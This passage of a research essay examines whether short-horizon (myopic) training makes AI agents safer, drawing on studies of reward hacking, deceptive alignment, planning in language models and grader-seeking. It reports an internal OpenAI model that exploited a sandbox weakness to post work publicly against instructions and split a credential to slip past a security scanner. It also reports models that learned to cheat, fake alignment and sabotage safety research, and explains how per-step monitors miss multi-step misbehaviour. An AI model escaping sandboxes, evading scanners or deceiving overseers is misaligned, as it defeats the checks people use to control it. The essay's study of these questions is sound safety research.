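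*SpecBench* varies task length, not the optimisation horizon. An earlier experiment by the same researchers kept the tasks fixed and let agents keep revising their code to raise its score on a simple speed test. Between step 10 and step 100, the gap between the success rates on that test and in realistic use grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. As when best-of-n sampling chooses among more replies, the agents optimised harder against a flawed score, but no training connected later rewards to earlier actions.

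### An internal model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff's use of an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they met the same obstacle.

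In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran. It wrote openly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

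OpenAI's earlier tests had missed such behaviour because they did not reflect how long the model would work in real use. Many of its safety controls also checked one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence did not. An overseer who approves steps separately, as in MONA, could miss such a sequence too.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and made several changes:

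- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, because its models had been getting worse at this as tasks went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

When OpenAI recreated some of the situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious attempts to get round the safeguards in the following weeks.

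The account does not separate the effects of the optimisation horizon from those of task length. OpenAI had trained the model for long tasks, but the model was also more capable and persistent than earlier ones, and it worked for longer. Forgotten instructions may explain some of the behaviour, and a myopically trained model could forget them too. The GitHub incident also involved conflicting instructions, and OpenAI does not say whether a fault in the training reward caused it. The episode is good evidence that long autonomous work needs different safeguards, but weak evidence about which training method makes such work safer.

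### The comparison that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of the optimisation horizon, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same long tasks, with the same flawed reward and the same approval for each step, and change only how many later rewards can reinforce an action. They would then need a separate measure of the true result, which neither the training nor the overseer could use, to assess how much damage each copy did.

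The researchers would also have to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the strength of optimisation, since a copy with a short horizon might hack less only because it had learned less. They could plot the true result for each horizon as training proceeds, as Gao and colleagues did for single replies. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different training methods, so the researchers should also compare copies that have reached the same flawed reward. If the copies with longer horizons had worse true results, the horizon itself would be adding to the damage. If their true results were the same, the strength of optimisation would matter more.

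The tasks should include some hacks that take one step and others that take many. If the argument for MONA is right, a shorter horizon should reduce the many-step hacks much more than the one-step hacks. Repeating the experiment with tasks of different lengths would show whether long tasks cause trouble even at a horizon of one step. Runs with a correct reward would show how much ability the model loses with a shorter horizon.

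## Does short-horizon training produce a short-horizon agent?

A developer can choose which later rewards reinforce an action, but not what the trained system will pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the coin stays there, so the developer can't tell from the reward which one the agent has learned.

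The horizon of a model's goals can likewise differ from its training horizon. A model trained at γ = 0 might still optimise for outcomes a year away, and a model trained on month-long tasks might optimise only for a high score at the end of the month.

### Why an agent that ignores the future should not deceive

Many safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal after release. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, described this deception as giving up reward now for reward later. An agent with myopic cognition should never make that trade, though they warned that nobody had yet defined the term precisely.

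They illustrate the problem with a button. Pressing it earns the agent 1 point in this episode and costs it 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the present presses the button. An agent that refrains gives up a point now for a later benefit, as a deceptive model would. Xu and Hubinger therefore want agents that reliably press, and they describe four reasons why a myopic agent might not:

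- **It expects its predecessors to think as it does.** If the agent presses in every episode, it gains 1 and loses 10 each time, for a total of −9. If it always refrains, it gets 0. An agent that expects its earlier self to have reached the same decision may refrain, even though refraining can't change the past.
- **It doesn't know when it exists.** Suppose pressing instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has a probability p of being one of them expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. A model that can't tell training from release might behave deceptively for a similar reason.
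- **It thinks its existence depends on its choice.** Suppose one button earns the agent 1 point and ends everything, while another costs it 1 point and gives its predecessor 10. If the predecessor might be simulating the agent to decide whether to let it exist, the agent may choose to pay.
- **It has a different goal.** An agent could care only about the present and have the goal of not pressing the button. Some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe.

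Xu and Hubinger think the last problem is unlikely to matter in practice. The danger would come from a goal such as "do well in training". Such a goal seems more complicated than most goals that developers train for, and Xu and Hubinger don't expect training to build it up gradually.

The other three require an agent that reasons about copies or simulations of itself. A later commenter on the essay argued that, given suitable training tasks, common reinforcement learning methods would discourage such reasoning in agents that seek reward, because these methods reinforce single actions and the selfish action earns more reward each time. The commenter expected more trouble if developers selected whole policies by their results.

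### An agent that assumes it can't influence anyone

Xu and Hubinger suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of choosing that would make an agent immune to these arguments. A separate essay, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposes one called "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). Under ordinary causal decision theory, an agent takes the action it expects to have the best effects. An LCDT agent does the same, but first cuts every causal link from its action to anybody else's decision and to its own later decisions, so it predicts those decisions as if they would be the same whatever it did.

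One test problem shows how this could prevent deception. An agent goes through training and then deployment, but can't tell which stage it is in. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and the overseer stops it. If it cooperates in training and defects after deployment, it earns 4. If it never defects, it earns 0.

An agent that always defects earns 1. An agent that defects at each stage with probability 5/8 earns about 1.56 on average, because it sometimes gets through training. An agent that plans ahead therefore gains by sometimes hiding its intentions. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the overseer, so it has no reason to cooperate during training. It always defects, and its developers discover this before they release it.

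The rule makes an agent much less useful. As the essay acknowledges, an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it assumes asking has no effect. If a person must read its answer before approving it, the agent has no reason to prefer a good answer, because it expects the same approval whatever it writes. LCDT therefore conflicts with the most obvious form of approval-directed behaviour. The agent also ignores its influence on its own later decisions, so it can't carry out a plan that depends on those decisions.

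The protection also depends on the agent recognising which parts of the world are agents. If it models a person as a collection of simple mechanisms, none of which is an agent, it can still deceive that person. The essay proposes using LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems, such as HCH, the imagined hierarchy of people that Hubinger wanted an AI to imitate. The rule clarifies what myopic cognition could be, but training at γ = 0 does not make a network especially likely to adopt it.

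### When selection looks further ahead than the learner

Myopic training can also fail with an agent that does no reasoning about the future at all. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent's reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

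| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. At γ = 0, the agent should learn to defect, and with a basic policy-gradient algorithm it nearly always did.

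The researchers then added population-based training, a method developers use to tune a learning algorithm's settings. It trains many agents at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes every agent's settings. Each agent still learned at γ = 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Agents that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards when the method compared them, so it copied them more often.

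This happened even when the algorithm compared agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so a single reward reflects some of the benefit of its earlier cooperation. The same correlation skewed a Q-learning agent's estimates even without population-based training. The agent usually repeated its last action, so its estimated score for cooperating came largely from cases where it had just cooperated, and its score for defecting from cases where it had just defected. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time at γ = 0.

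As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves the agents between copies of the environment at every step. When one agent cooperates, the benefit goes to the next agent to arrive, so cooperating no longer helps an agent outcompete the others. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents.

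Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a system predicted which news articles people would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its subject, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The system could therefore improve its score by making its audience easier to predict. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster.

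These agents were tiny, and the one in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they had goals about the future. The results show that γ = 0 doesn't by itself make a whole training process myopic. A company could train a chatbot on single replies and still create a longer horizon by repeatedly keeping whichever version retained the most users.

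### How goals could reach beyond the episode

A larger worry is that a capable model could acquire goals that extend beyond the period its training measured. Carlsmith calls these beyond-episode goals. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly punishes the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If the model learns from what happens within a month of each action, the episode is a month long, however long the model later works.

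Even month-long training episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about the distant future. No reward in training can depend on what happens in a trillion years, and a model that sacrifices reward during the month for something later will normally score worse. However, a model with a long-term goal can still score well if it pursues high scores in training as a means to that goal.

Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on longer episodes gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and understands them better, so it would already have much of what it needs to pursue a longer-term goal. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes.

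Short episodes can carry the same risk if the evaluator rewards long-term planning. Suppose a company wants an AI to maximise next year's profit, and an evaluator scores each short piece of work by how much it seems likely to help. The model might learn to care about next year's profit, or only to impress the evaluator. If it learns to care about profit, it has a beyond-episode goal, even though training never used a reward from after the episode ended.

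Carlsmith sees two reasons why this method could be riskier than training on long episodes. First, episode length no longer limits how far ahead the model learns to look, because the evaluator decides which consequences count. Second, the evaluator's predictions are less precise than real results. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but not whether it will harm other people, so training can't distinguish a model that cares about such harm from one that doesn't.

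This is a serious problem for MONA, because the overseer's approval may train a model to pursue the later results the overseer has in mind. Even ordinary safety training can work this way. Carlsmith points out that developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years.

He also explains how a model with only short-term goals could produce long-term plans. For example, a user might ask an AI for a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. The AI's only goal is a high immediate rating for each step it suggests. If the user can recognise good steps, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that really lead to the money. The plan extends to the end of next year, even though the AI's goal ends with the rating. This works only if the user can judge the steps well enough and developers can reliably produce an AI with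 such a limited goal.

### Shah's default prediction

Rohin Shah, now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks training is more likely to produce short-term reward-seekers than AI systems with ambitions to take over the world. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted that developers might accidentally, and perhaps easily, train models to be deceptive. But he didn't expect them to run reinforcement learning over year-long tasks, and suggested "a week or a month at most". Wiblin, who interviewed him, gave the present limit as a week in a published summary.

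Shah's default prediction is that such a model learns to take any chance to get a high score within that time. He thinks a model would need much longer-term goals to have a reason to take over the world. Deception learned on shorter tasks might still generalise to longer ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out.

Carlsmith and Shah both think that training does not directly reward goals that extend beyond the episode, but that such goals could arise anyway. Carlsmith gives more weight to the ways they could arise. He also notes that a model that cares only about reward within a month could support an attempt to seize control of the reward system, if the attempt would increase its reward before the month ended. Longer training tasks would therefore make Shah's limit less reassuring. Models such as OpenAI's long-running agent already work for long periods, though this doesn't show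 how long their training episodes were.

Shah's argument covers ordinary RL as well as myopic training. If he is right that ordinary RL on week-long tasks normally produces goals that last about a week, shortening the horizon to one step would mainly prevent reward hacking within the week. It would add less protection against long-term goals, which would already be unlikely. His limit on the length of training tasks doesn't address short episodes in which the evaluator rewards long-term planning.

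### Do language models prepare for later words?

Researchers can test part of this question by looking inside language models, which are first trained to predict the next token. Each prediction is scored separately, but a model can reuse its earlier calculations when it predicts later tokens. Training therefore adjusts those calculations partly according to how much they help with later predictions, so it is not purely myopic.

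Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for the information about later tokens that researchers find inside models. In *pre-caching*, the model calculates something now because it will be useful later. In *breadcrumbs*, the calculation helps with the present token and also turns out to be useful later. To test which explanation holds, Wu, Morris and Levine trained some models myopically, by blocking the signal from later predictions to earlier calculations.

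In an artificial task that required preparation, myopic training failed almost completely. In one version, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26. On ordinary text, the difference was small for GPT-2, an early language model, whose loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. In a series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size.

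*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger gap in very small models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under ordinary training and 3.29 under myopic training. But in Gemma 2, a larger model, the internal features that best predicted later tokens tended to be those that mattered for the next token. This fits the breadcrumbs explanation better than deliberate preparation.

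*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of planning, in how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model activated an internal feature for "rabbit" before it wrote the next line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers changed the feature, the model wrote a line with a different rhyme and different words leading to it.

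Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test whether language models plan ahead in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count an internal representation as planning only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to write earlier text that prepares for it. When a 14-billion-parameter model completed the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" led it to write "an" instead of "a". Disabling those features made "an" less likely. The smallest models in the same family always wrote "a". When writing couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, although they often found a rhyme.

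Finding information about a later word inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, detected the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to the new rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, almost none did, because those models kept referring back to the word at the end of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) used a different method and found evidence of planning in 23 open models, so whether researchers find planning depends partly on how they test for it.

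These studies show that planning can develop without explicit instruction to plan, and that it becomes more common in larger models. They also show that treating each reply as a single step does not prevent planning within the reply. But choosing a rhyme eight words ahead is useful for the reply itself, so it is compatible with a goal that ends with the reply and provides little evidence about whether the model has goals that extend beyond it.

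### Models that learn to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested more directly what a model pursues. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and without safety training. They then examined how far each version would follow the preferences of a *grader*, the system that scores its work, when someone else wanted the opposite.

They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One set of documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then measured

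grader gap = how often the first copy writes compact loops − how often the second copy does.

If the first copy writes compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing the copies helps rule out that the documents merely reminded the model of such loops.

The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The grader's supposed preferences also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version was much less sensitive to this.

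Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In one, the hacking had increased the grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in the other, which seemed to have learned the habit less thoroughly.

The growing gap supports Shah's prediction that training produces models that seek high scores, but it doesn't show how far ahead those models look. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid retraining so that it can pursue another goal later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same project, says the results fit both explanations, though present models are probably closer to the first.

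In a related study published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacking, then trained it on real coding tasks it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, but it also reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and tried to sabotage safety research, none of which the tasks had rewarded. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in similar chats, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

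This is evidence against the simplest version of Shah's prediction, in which a model that learns to cheat on short tasks learns only to collect reward on them. It does not establish that the model had acquired a lasting goal. Shah thinks many apparent examples of scheming look more like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction, and playing that role could explain sabotage without a stable long-term plan.

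Anthropic also found that the misbehaviour spread much less if it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, so the difference came from how the cheating was presented. The optimisation horizon is therefore only one influence on what a model learns from its rewards. Anthropic did not compare horizons, so the study can't show whether myopic training would have prevented the spread.

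### Evidence that would separate the two views

The follow-up to the grader experiments proposes a way to look for longer-term motives. Researchers would change a model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term goals, but not its beliefs about what they reward. A model that simply wants a high score should behave the same either way, while one that pleases graders to serve its long-term goals should stop once it believes they can't affect those goals.

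To study the effect of training horizon, researchers could apply this test to copies of one model trained in three ways: on short tasks with immediate results, on short tasks with approval for long-term planning, and on long tasks with ordinary RL. They could also test whether each copy would give up a little reward now for an advantage after the episode ends.

The results would support Shah's view if the copies generally ignored such advantages and their concern for the future grew only in line with the length of their training episodes. They would support Carlsmith's concern if copies trained on long tasks, or on approval for long-term planning, accepted losses for benefits well beyond anything training had rewarded. If the copies trained on approval for long-term planning did this as often as those trained on long tasks, MONA would be much less reassuring about long-term goals, even if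 it still prevented multi-step reward hacking.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. A model that recognised the test might hide a long-term goal. The invented documents might also not change the model's beliefs, or might alter its behaviour in other ways. Researchers would therefore need to check that the same test can detect long-term goals in models deliberately trained to have them.
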